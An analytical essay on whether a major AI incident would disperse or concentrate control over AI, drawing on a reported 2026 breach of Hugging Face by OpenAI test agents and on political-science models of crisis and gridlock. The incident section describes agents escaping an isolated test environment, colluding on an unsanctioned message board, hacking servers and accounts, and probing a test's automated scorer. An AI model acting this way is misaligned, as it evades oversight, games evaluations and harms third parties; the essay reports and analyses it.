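# How a major AI incident could disperse control over AI

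## What dispersal of control means, and why many expect the opposite

Control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the power to decide how people build, use and restrict AI systems. Many actors share it. Some companies train the models, others make the chips that the models run on, legislatures write rules, and regulators, courts and outside researchers check what the companies do. Many forecasters expect a serious AI accident or attack to concentrate control in a national government or a few companies. It could also disperse control, leaving more people and institutions with a say than before.

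A *major AI incident* is an event that the public attributes to AI and that is harmful or alarming enough to put control of AI on the national agenda. *Dispersal* is a rise in the number of independent actors who can decide how to build, use or restrict AI. A new agency that takes its orders from the White House doesn't add to that number, because it isn't independent. *Consolidation* is a fall in the number, whether control passes to a government or to companies. Neither outcome is good in itself. Dispersal can keep one actor from abusing its power over AI, but it can also leave nobody able to stop a dangerous model.

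The test for a major incident is political, so it is narrower than the usual test. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, hosts a monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) classes a break-in as an incident because an AI agent directly harmed property and an organization's assets. Many events meet that standard without ever getting a legislature's attention.

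### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task on its own, for instance by running code.) OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It had tried to seal the test environment off from the internet, but the agents got out. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of the activity, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and no human directed the attack.

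Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

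The public learned all this in pieces, over six weeks:

- **July 16.** Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not yet know which model lay behind it.
- **July 21.** OpenAI (2026) said that its models were responsible. A security alert had gone off at OpenAI on July 19, and its staff had made the connection and told Hugging Face on July 20.
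- **July 28 and 29.** OpenAI added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. It then named METR and Redwood as outside assessors.
- **August 5.** OpenAI first described the message board, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference.
- **August 26.** OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages of their own, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts.

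For five days, the AI behind the attack had no known owner. The August reports then shifted attention to what OpenAI had known beforehand. In late May, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced an alert to the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised against stopping it as unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signals.

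Accounts of the motive changed too. In July OpenAI described agents going to extreme lengths to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, since many agents had already obtained the answers by other means.

The main events are well established, because Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI had said anything, and OpenAI and the outside investigators agree on them. The exact counts and the motive are less certain. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the period they could examine, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but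 used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The reported damage from the breach was modest, so if it counts as a major AI incident, that is because it was alarming. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" for the world.

### The layers of control

An event like this rarely moves all control in one direction, because control of AI comes in layers that different actors can hold separately.

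| Layer | What its holder can decide | A change that disperses it | A change that consolidates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Who gets the processors that train and run models | More firms and countries produce advanced chips | A government rations the supply |
| Model weights | Who can copy, run or alter a trained model | A developer publishes its weights | A government takes custody of them |
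| Access to models | Who may use a running model, and for what | Users spread out over many providers | One gatekeeper vets all users of the strongest models |
| Rules | What the law requires or forbids | States and cities pass their own laws | Congress overrides state laws |
| Oversight | Who may inspect models and publish the findings | Outside researchers gain entry to several companies | One agency does all the testing in secret |

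Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. A *closed model* runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorizes, so the developer can refuse a user, block a request or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Publishing weights therefore disperses control over both the weights layer and the access layer, but not over chips, which large models still need in large numbers.

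During the breach, Hugging Face needed to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first sent the material to closed models from commercial providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. It later advised other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it, but said this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

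In the United States, valid federal law outranks state law, and *preemption* is when federal law displaces state law. *Floor preemption* displaces weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. Where there is no national law above them, differing state or local laws on one subject form a *patchwork*. Rules can be consolidated without becoming stricter. Suppose Congress preempted every state AI law and put almost nothing in their place. AI companies would face fewer restrictions, but the rules layer would be completely consolidated, because Congress would now decide what fifty state legislatures had decided before.

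OpenAI's response to the breach moved different layers of control in different directions within a few weeks. The company quarantined the research model's weights and tightened access to its weights in general. It admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives vetted defenders access to its cyber capabilities. This helped Hugging Face, but OpenAI still decided who got in. Oversight widened a little when three outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, on terms OpenAI had agreed to.

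### Counting the controllers

A plain count of actors is a poor guide to dispersal, since it treats a giant and a newcomer alike. A better measure is the effective number of controllers:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one actor's share of a layer, and the shares add up to 1. Economists use the sum of squared shares to measure how concentrated a market is, and political scientists use its inverse to count the parties that matter in a parliament. The sum is the chance that the same actor controls two units picked at random, such as two requests that users send to AI models. If all the actors are equal in size, N is the number of actors.

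Suppose three companies serve 50, 30 and 20 percent of all requests (the shares are invented). The squares of these shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so N is about 2.6. If users lose trust in the largest company after an incident and two new providers pick up business, the shares might become 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15 percent. The squares would then add up to 0.215 and N would rise to about 4.7, a substantial dispersal of the access layer. If the five shares were instead 92, 2, 2, 2 and 2 percent, N would be only about 1.2, even though there would still be five companies.

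N misses some forms of control, most seriously the power to veto. In June 2026, the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of a powerful model from the AI company Anthropic. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how officials, intelligence agencies, a cloud provider and the company improvised the decision when it was unsettled who had the authority to make it. Because the government served none of Fable 5's users, a calculation of market shares would have counted it as zero, even though it could get the model restricted. Legal authority that nobody has used yet is even harder to detect from market shares.

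Overlooking dependence causes a similar error. If five providers all rent from one cloud company, that company has some control over all of them, so counting them as five separate controllers overstates how dispersed control is. Vetoes also complicate the idea of dispersal, because giving ten actors the power to block a model spreads that power but makes it harder for anyone to get the model approved.

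The answer also depends on whether one counts developers in one country or worldwide. Imagine five equal American companies and no serious developers elsewhere, so that N is 5 both in the United States and in the world. The US government then merges the five into one national project, and N in the United States falls to 1. If four other countries respond by building projects of the same size, N for the world returns to 5, even though control within the United States has consolidated.

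The measure works best for chips, weights and access, where shares are meaningful. For rules and oversight, a list of who can make decisions and who can block them is usually more informative.

### The case for consolidation

The best-known argument that crises concentrate power comes from *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the American economist and historian Robert Higgs. Higgs argued that the US federal government grew so large in the twentieth century through a ratchet effect, in which government expands in an emergency and shrinks afterwards, but never all the way back.

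Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, describes the mechanism. In normal times, almost every important proposal has organized opponents strong enough to block or weaken it, a situation he compares to a logjam. Then a crisis frightens people, and they demand that the government act, mostly without a definite idea of how. Officials mostly turn to existing plans. Some are the government's own, such as the Justice Department's old wish list that became most of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Others come from interest groups, like the farm subsidies of 1933, and a few are new. Each group drops its objections to the others' favorite measures in return for its own, and this breaks the logjam. The president gains most, because he is freest to act just when Congress is most willing to give him power.

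Higgs divides the episode into five phases: normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. He claims that in the last phase government is larger than it was before the crisis, and also larger than it would have been had it kept growing at the old rate.

The history he draws on includes outright takeovers. According to a summary of his book by his publisher, the Independent Institute, the National War Labor Board could enforce its decisions during the Second World War by having the government seize plants, and dozens of seizure orders followed. Institutions from one crisis were also revived in the next. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation of the Depression copied a finance corporation from the First World War.

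This could plausibly carry over to AI, and some of the plans already exist. The Biden administration used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results. The Cairo Review notes a draft Senate bill that mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

But the ratchet supports consolidation less strongly than it seems to. Higgs himself says a crisis is not enough to expand government; the public must already regard government as the rescuer of first resort. Unemployment reached 18 percent in the depression of 1893–1896, yet President Grover Cleveland successfully refused federal relief. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), objects that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet still built one of the largest governments in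 the developed world relative to its economy. That suggests governments would have grown a good deal without any crises.

Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, tested Higgs's idea on 69 countries that went through growth crises between 1975 and 2015. They found "some evidence" of ratchets, with certain crisis policies tending to stay whichever party governed next. They also found that government size and regulation grew more where the left was in power when the crisis hit. This moderately supports Higgs, but the evidence comes from economic slumps, which are rather different from an alarming technology.

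Higgs's ratchet tracks the size, scope and power of government as a whole, which can grow without consolidating. If a crisis led Congress, thirty states and a hundred cities all to regulate AI, government would have grown as he predicts, but control over the rules layer would have dispersed. The ratchet implies consolidation only if the national government, and the president in particular, captures most of the growth. Higgs thinks it does, but his argument also depends on the logjam breaking.

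Forecasts about AI itself are more direct. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.) He argued that no startup could handle superintelligence and that the national security state would step in as the race with China tightened. He thus expected the race to trigger government control, with an accident at most speeding it up. A year later, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examined how to make a US government project safer, without claiming that such a project was the likely outcome. By June 2026, Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, a data company with large government contracts, had by his own account spent six months telling the heads of big companies that "we're going to be nationalized" (Fortune, 2026).

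The Cairo Review's forecast is more careful and so harder to dismiss. It predicts that the US government will move in stages, starting with reporting and testing, then adding conditions on training and release, and then classified work and government priority over computing capacity. Formal seizure becomes a serious option only if those measures fail or a crisis strikes. Throughout, the *frontier labs*, the companies that develop the most capable models, stay in private hands while the government gains a say over who holds the weights, who gets access and when a model is released. *Soft Nationalization*, an earlier analysis of the same path, also separates owning frontier AI from controlling it, and predicts that Washington will want only certain kinds of control. On this view, control could become much more concentrated without a change of ownership to draw attention to it. But the Cairo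 Review also argues that each time Washington gains leverage over American models, users who fear losing access find open-weight models more attractive, especially Chinese ones.

Companies could gain power instead. The labs understand their technology better than regulators do, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* suggests that firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. An incident that only the labs knew how to clean up would give them more bargaining power.

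There are few numerical estimates for any of this. In Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), 82 forecasters on the public forecasting site gave a 20 percent chance of a takeover before 2029. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company* (2026) shows that traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the odds of a takeover before 2030 at 37 percent on March 18, 2026. Both figures predate the Hugging Face breach, and neither question mentions an incident.

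They do imply a ceiling. The chance of a takeover given an incident cannot exceed the overall chance of a takeover divided by the chance of an incident:

P(takeover | incident) ≤ P(takeover) / P(incident)

If a major incident has a 50 percent chance of happening within the period, the chance that it would lead to a government takeover is at most 40 percent on Metaculus's figure and 74 percent on Kalshi's. If an incident is practically certain, those limits drop to 20 and 37 percent. Someone who is confident that a major incident would end in a government takeover therefore has to believe either that such an incident is unlikely or that both forecasts are much too low.

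## Why shocking events often fail to change policy

Higgs's ratchet operates only after a crisis has broken a deadlock in the legislature, and many crises never do. The political scientists Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many opportunities for major policy change arise, but most pass before anyone uses them. An AI incident could therefore alarm a whole country without changing any laws.

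### From event to law

The standard account of these opportunities comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who described policymaking as three separate streams in a 1984 book. The problem stream consists of conditions that people want government to deal with, the policy stream consists of proposals, and the politics stream covers party strength, interest groups and the national mood. A *policy window* is a short period in which the three can come together. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea to an older "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions and participants exist independently and combine unpredictably.

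Attention often moves on before anyone can develop a solution from scratch. As Cairney and Zahariadis point out, the solution may therefore have to exist before officials notice the problem.

A *focusing event* is a sudden, harmful and widely known event that draws attention to a policy problem. Kingdon used the term for almost anything that helped get a problem noticed, including a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2018), a political scientist who studies the politics of disasters, thinks this was too broad. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his narrower definition, which requires the event to be sudden and fairly rare, and to do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. That harm must fall, at least potentially, on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls these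 events *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

The Hugging Face breach fits most of this. It was sudden, nothing quite like it had happened before, and it threatened an identifiable community, the developers who share their work on the platform. It fits the last part less well, because the public did not learn of OpenAI's earlier warning signs until August.

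Between an event and a law, five things have to go right. People have to pay attention. They have to agree, at least roughly, on what caused the event. Somebody needs a proposal that is ready to use, a coalition has to form behind it, and the legislature has to enact it before attention fades. This sequence is tidier than Kingdon's streams, but it helps to locate failures. The chance of a law is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded:

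P(law) = P(attention) × P(agreed cause) × P(ready proposal) × P(coalition) × P(enactment)

If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance (an invented figure), the chance of a law is only about 33 percent. If the coalition step has a 20 percent chance and the other steps are certain, the chance of a law is 20 percent, and extra attention will not raise it. A more shocking event makes a law more likely only to the extent that it also makes the later steps easier.

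### Where the sequence breaks

Attention is the easiest step to measure. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of emerging diseases in the *New York Times* and in the Congressional Record, the official account of debates in Congress, from 1995 to 2020. Rising COVID-19 cases increased both, but mentions in the *Times* increased far more. Avian flu never infected more than 120 people a year in the outbreak they describe. Congress discussed it more when cases rose, but the rise had no clear effect on coverage in the *Times*. Press coverage is therefore an unreliable guide to what legislators are thinking about, though the COVID-19 estimates rest on only nine months of data.

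Attention also fades. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle that begins with "alarmed discovery" of a problem and ends with people losing interest as they realize what they would have to give up to solve it.

Disagreement about the cause of an event, and about whom to blame, can stop a response while attention is still high. School shootings in the United States regularly reach the political agenda but often change no laws. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such divisive subjects, advocates flood the debate with their own account of the problem to leave less room for their opponents'. The Hugging Face breach allows the same kind of dispute. Some people could blame one company's poor containment and call for better security rules. Others could argue that nobody should train such models at all. Still others could point out that commercial safety filters got in the defenders'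 way, and argue for more open-weight models.

Even where people agree on the cause, they may have no plan ready to enact. Higgs's example of the PATRIOT Act shows how valuable a finished plan can be. The available plans also affect whether control disperses. If the only detailed proposal is for a federal licensing agency, a successful response to an AI incident will probably consolidate control over the rules. If a bill guaranteeing outside researchers access to AI companies were ready instead, the same incident could spread control over oversight.

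Even with intense attention and a specific proposal, a policy change needs a coalition large enough to pass it. In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. The shooting drew intense attention, and Texas legislators introduced a bill to raise the minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles from 18 to 21. Two Republicans joined the Democrats to get it out of committee, but it lacked the votes to pass and died soon afterwards.

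*Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2025) describes one way that parties prevent such coalitions. A Republican legislator in California told Chen and Kappelman that the party had threatened consequences for speaking about gun control after a shooting in the legislator's district, and had said that defending the seat would cost a million dollars per tweet. They could not confirm the threat, but they found that the legislator did not tweet about any firearms proposal for 181 days after the shooting. Some bills in Congress need more than a simple majority, so even a fairly large coalition can fail there.

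Finally, a legislature may pass many laws that do little about the cause of an event. DeLeo and colleagues list eleven laws that Congress passed in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. The laws paid for testing and care, supported businesses and households, and loosened the rules of existing programs. None was meant to prevent another pandemic. After an AI incident, a legislature could similarly give more money to the agencies that already deal with cybersecurity without changing who may train or release a model.

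Shocking events do sometimes change policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills.

### Natural disasters in 85 countries

There are examples on both sides, so a comparison of many countries is more useful. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested the idea that disasters push governments into reform, which they call the disaster-reform hypothesis.

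Their data on policy came from the Hyogo Framework for Action, an international plan of 2005 for reducing the risk of disasters. Between 2007 and 2015, governments reported their own progress on 22 activities, in areas such as early warning and preparedness. They scored each activity from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). For 85 countries, the researchers compared the earlier reports with the later ones:

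Policy change = average score in 2011–2015 − average score in 2007–2011

They then measured how hard disasters had hit each country by its own standards:

Exposure = average in 2007–2011 / the country's long-term average

They calculated exposure separately for the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. A value above 1 means the period was worse than usual for that country. Comparing each country with its own past matters because the hypothesis concerns exceptional events, and a flood that would be exceptional in one country happens every year in another.

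About three quarters of the countries reported progress, but those that had suffered unusually badly made no more progress than the rest. The link between exposure and policy change was "very weak and slightly negative" on all four measures. Changing the baseline from forty years to ten barely changed the result, nor did controlling for income, type of hazard and starting score.

Individual countries responded very differently. Japan's economic losses were 3.4 times its thirty-year average in a period that included the 2011 earthquake, tsunami and Fukushima nuclear disaster, but its policy score did not change. Chile's losses were about 5.5 times its average, and its score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest gain. Something other than the size of the shock must explain the difference.

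The scores are the weak point of the study. Most came from officials in the agencies that handle disasters, and no outside body verified them. Nohrstedt and colleagues argue that governments had little reason to cheat, since the scores carried no reward or penalty. But a government whose warning system has just failed may honestly give itself a lower score even while it fixes the system, which would hide real reform. The sample is also fairly small. With 85 countries, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.2 in either direction, so the study could have missed a modest positive effect.

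Natural hazards are also an imperfect comparison for AI. Earthquakes and floods recur, and most governments have agencies and routines for them, while an AI incident may be the first of its kind. Unlike an earthquake, an AI incident usually has a developer, which gives the public someone to hold responsible but also means that a wealthy industry may oppose new rules. Some of these differences could make reform more likely and others less likely, so the study is weak evidence of how often AI incidents would lead to new law. It is better evidence against the assumption that a worse disaster reliably brings more reform.

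It also measures national policy. Nohrstedt and colleagues point out that change after a disaster often happens locally, through households and community groups. If control spread downwards after a disaster, the national scores could miss most of it.

### How one shooting produces opposite laws

Gun policy in the United States is closer to AI policy in some ways, because organized groups fight over it and each state can pass its own laws. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) compares what state legislatures did before and after mass shootings in their states with what legislatures did in other states. The data, described more fully in a 2019 working paper by Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, cover 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014. The study counts a shooting if it killed at least four people, had no link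 to gangs, drugs or other crime, and was not mainly a family killing.

A mass shooting led to about 15 percent more gun bills in the state where it happened over the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Mass shootings caused only 0.13 percent of gun deaths in the period, but each death in one prompted roughly as many bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides, though that estimate is imprecise. An hour of gun-related news on the main evening programs after a shooting corresponded to 13 percent more bills, but the deadliest shootings also got the most coverage, so the effects of coverage and deaths are hard to separate.

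The effect of mass shootings on gun laws depended on which party controlled the state legislature. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on the laws enacted under Democratic control or, overall, on laws that tightened restrictions.

This follows from the sequence above. Legislators disagreed about what had caused the deaths. Many Democrats blamed easy access to guns, while many Republicans blamed the absence of anyone armed who could have stopped the killer. After a shooting at Santa Fe High School, Texas expanded a program that trains teachers to carry weapons, and one Republican legislator argued that "what stops people with guns is other people with guns." Supporters of gun rights were also better organized in these years. Gun-control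 groups had less than a tenth of the membership of the National Rifle Association, the largest gun-rights group. Poliquin has since told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expects gun-control advocates in future to have specific policies ready to promote whenever the issue makes news.

Chen and Kappelman used votes on gun bills between 2011 and 2022 to score 1,864 legislators in six states on a scale from −1 to 1. They then examined the effect of 28 mass shootings on those scores. On average, a shooting in a legislator's own district did not change how he or she voted. In California the estimated effect was −0.023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.11. Some individual shootings seemed to shift votes, in both directions. Five California legislators said in interviews that shootings in their districts had influenced what they did, but the voting records did not show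 this.

Chen and Kappelman acknowledge that their scale can't show increased support from a Democrat who already votes for every gun restriction. But the two studies are consistent if a shooting mainly puts guns on the agenda and the majority party then passes more of what it already wanted. If AI became as partisan as guns, one major incident could lead some states to restrict AI companies and others to protect them, even if hardly any legislators changed position.

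The findings on enacted laws are less certain than those on bills. Luca and colleagues had two people read a summary of each law, and could use only the 37 percent that both readers classed as tightening or both as loosening. Their estimate for tightening laws was imprecise, so a real effect may have gone undetected. Tightening laws did increase under both parties after shootings that killed ten or more people, but that result depends on only eleven observations. The researchers also could not detect a national reaction, because they compared states with one another.

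These diverging laws did not disperse control over guns. State legislatures were already the main regulators, so a burst of lawmaking added no new decision-maker. If anything, the states had been consolidating control. Luca and colleagues note that state laws of recent decades have overridden many local gun rules. By contrast, a state legislature that passed its first serious AI law after an incident would become a new independent actor in the rules layer.

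### Would an AI warning shot work?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot." People who work on AI risk generally use that term for an incident that alarms people into effective action before something worse happens. To do so, the incident has to occur early enough for action to help. It also has to meet several other conditions, and the breach met some better than others.

| Condition | What it requires | The Hugging Face breach |
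|---|---|---|
| Vivid harm | People feel the harm or can easily picture it | Weak: agents copied private code, but the damage was modest |
| Suddenness | The harm comes at once, before people can get used to it | Partial: the attack took three days, the disclosures six weeks |
| Surprise | The event goes beyond what people had thought plausible | Partial: cyberattacks are familiar, hundreds of cooperating AI agents are not |
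| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Strong: OpenAI and outside investigators agree |
| Backlash | People want to restrain AI development instead of speeding it up | Unclear: Hugging Face also needed an AI model to analyze the attack |
| Available response | Advocates have a legitimate, workable proposal ready | Partial: proposals range from testing rules to nationalization |

More harmful incidents would not necessarily be more likely to change policy. Suppose terrorists used AI to design a virus that caused a pandemic. The pandemic would shock people, but investigators might never prove that AI had played a part; they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Doctors would also be using AI to look for treatments, which would make a backlash against AI less likely. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid might be easier to trace, but the obvious reaction would be to buy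 AI defenses.

Earlier cyberattacks suggest that public and political attention depends more on disruption to daily life than on technical seriousness. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but few people outside cybersecurity remember it. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused no physical damage, but it led to fuel shortages and panic buying across the southeastern United States, and the White House got involved.

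These conditions count a warning shot as successful only if it restrains AI development, but an incident can change who controls AI without doing that. For example, a government might respond to a cyberattack by giving a few vetted companies early access to the strongest models. The attack would have failed as a warning shot because AI development would continue as before, but control over access would have changed and probably consolidated.

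Others are more optimistic about what incidents can do, and they have evidence too. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it studied changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field, and that they could spur interest groups into action. The attacks of September 11, 2001, changed aviation security around the world. Incidents can also change how people vote. *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) found that mass shootings reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they happened. Comparing successful shootings with failed ones gave similar results.

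A swing of that size can decide a close race, but most legislators could ignore it, which may help explain why Chen and Kappelman found no average change in their votes. There is fairly strong evidence that shocking events change the agenda, but much weaker evidence that they change the law in a predictable direction. Gun policy may also be unusually hard to change. Nohrstedt and colleagues say that the effect of a surge in attention depends partly on how polarized the subject is. If AI does not divide the parties as guns do, a coalition could form more easily after an incident.

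People disagree about whether repeated incidents would make policy change more likely. DeLeo and colleagues report that single events tend not to open policy windows, which open as experience of a problem accumulates, sometimes helped by experience from neighboring places. If that holds for AI, the breach could contribute to a law that passes only after a later incident. But people might get used to break-ins by AI agents, as they have got used to stolen passwords, and each new breach would attract less attention. Research on disasters gives some support to the first view, but it mostly concerns hazards that people already understood.

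### When no law passes

A failure to change policy does not by itself disperse control over AI. If Congress holds hearings on an AI incident and then passes nothing, the effective number of controllers stays the same, because the same companies still hold the same model weights and the same officials have the same powers over them. The number could even fall if users were already moving to one large provider and continued to do so while Congress debated.

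When Congress does not act, others still can. A state legislature can pass a law that Congress has not preempted, users can change providers, and a foreign government can pay for its own model. Control disperses only if some of them act and their decisions have an effect.

Local resistance to gun laws shows how uncertain that effect can be. More than 400 cities and towns in 20 states have adopted resolutions opposing the enforcement of new gun restrictions, according to the UCLA Anderson Review, which cites the news organization The Trace. These are called "Second Amendment sanctuary" resolutions, after the constitutional right to bear arms. Such a resolution could amount to a veto if only the local police enforced a restriction, but if state police and courts kept applying the law, the town would have objected and gained almost no control.

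## How a divided government blocks a national response

After an AI incident, most members of Congress might want a new law and still fail to pass one, because a few members hold the deciding votes. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel models how those few can keep a legislature deadlocked over a policy that most members dislike.

### The pivotal members

Krehbiel places the members on a line from left to right. Each has a favorite policy and votes for whichever option is closer to it. If a bare majority could pass any bill, the favorite policy of the *median member*, who has as many colleagues on the left as on the right, would win because no majority would prefer anything else.

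Most federal laws need more than a bare majority. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster a bill, which means prolonging debate to prevent a vote, and ending the debate takes 60 of the 100 senators. The *filibuster pivot* is the senator whose vote completes the 60. The president can also veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators if everyone votes. The *veto pivot* is the senator whose vote completes the 67.

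Suppose the president is on the far right. The president would veto a bill that moves policy to the left, so its supporters need the 67 leftmost senators to override the veto, and the 67th from the left is the hardest of them to win over. The president would sign a bill that moves policy to the right, but it still needs 60 votes to end debate. Its supporters therefore need every senator from the 41st from the left rightward, and the 41st is the hardest to win over.

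If current policy lies between the policies preferred by the 41st and 67th senators, one of the two will oppose any change and have enough allies to block it. No winning coalition in the legislature can replace a policy in this range, which is called the *gridlock interval*.

### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, while Donald Trump, a Republican who has repeatedly argued that AI needs little regulation, remained president. KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* reports a 56 to 44 Democratic majority in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a House majority of "at least" 259 to 173, which leaves three of the 435 seats unaccounted for.

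| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 to 262 | 28 to 31 |

These figures assume that every member votes and no Democrat defects. Before the election, the Democrats held 47 Senate seats and would have needed 20 Republicans to override a veto. The election brought an override much closer, but it would still be very difficult, because the deciding vote would come from the eleventh most moderate Republican. During Trump's first term, Congress overrode only one of his ten vetoes. *As US Democrats look to next era, the veto and the filibuster* (News, 2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said after the election that Trump would "of course" not sign everything the Democrats passed.

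Some Democrats want to abolish the filibuster. Schumer deflected a question about this on December 1, according to Stella's *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader* (2026). In Krehbiel's model, abolition would do little for a Democratic AI bill while Trump is president, since a bill that he vetoes needs 67 senators anyway. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) similarly concludes that the veto could make all five reforms that Democrats are weighing ineffective until 2029. Senator Elizabeth Warren has suggested using budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass some budget measures, but the president can veto those too.

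The left end of the interval also affects dispersal. Trump would probably sign a bill that preempted state AI laws without setting strict federal rules, but even if all 44 Republicans supported it, they would need 16 Democrats to end debate. The deadlock that prevents a strong national regulator therefore also helps states keep control of their own AI rules, though it doesn't stop the president from acting without Congress.

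### How an incident could break the deadlock

An incident can break a deadlock by changing what the pivotal senator wants, or by making current policy look so bad that the senator prefers a bill he or she would have rejected before.

In an invented example, policies fall on a scale from 0, a ban on developing the most powerful models, to 100, no federal rules at all. The 41st senator's favorite policy is at 30, the median's at 40, the 60th's at 55, the 67th's at 70 and the president's at 90. Senators place current policy, which consists largely of voluntary commitments, at 65. Since 65 lies between 30 and 70, nothing can pass.

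Now agents from an AI company attack a hospital network, and senators realize that the voluntary commitments restrain companies much less than they had thought. They now judge current policy to be at 80, although no law has changed. The 67th senator will accept any bill that is at least as close to 70 as 80 is. If v is this senator's favorite policy and q is current policy, and q is greater than v, the strictest acceptable bill is:

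b = 2v − q = 2 × 70 − 80 = 60

The median senator would like 40 but can get only 60. The table shows what happens if the attack also changes the 67th senator's favorite policy.

| Case | 67th senator's favorite | Current policy | Stricter bills that survive a veto | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 70 | 65 | None | Deadlock |
| Current policy looks worse | 70 | 80 | 60 or above | A weak law, at 60 |
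| The 67th senator wants stricter rules | 60 | 65 | 55 or above | A somewhat stricter law, at 55 |
| Both | 60 | 80 | 40 or above | The median senator's favorite, at 40 |

The second row shows why a bill to create a strong AI regulator can fail when most members want some law. Suppose the regulator is at 40 and current policy is at 80. Every senator whose favorite policy is below 60 prefers the regulator. That includes at least the 60 leftmost senators, so the bill gets through the Senate. Trump vetoes it. The 67th senator prefers current policy, which is 10 points from his or her favorite, to the regulator, which is 30 points away. The veto therefore stands, even though at least 67 senators wanted a stricter law.

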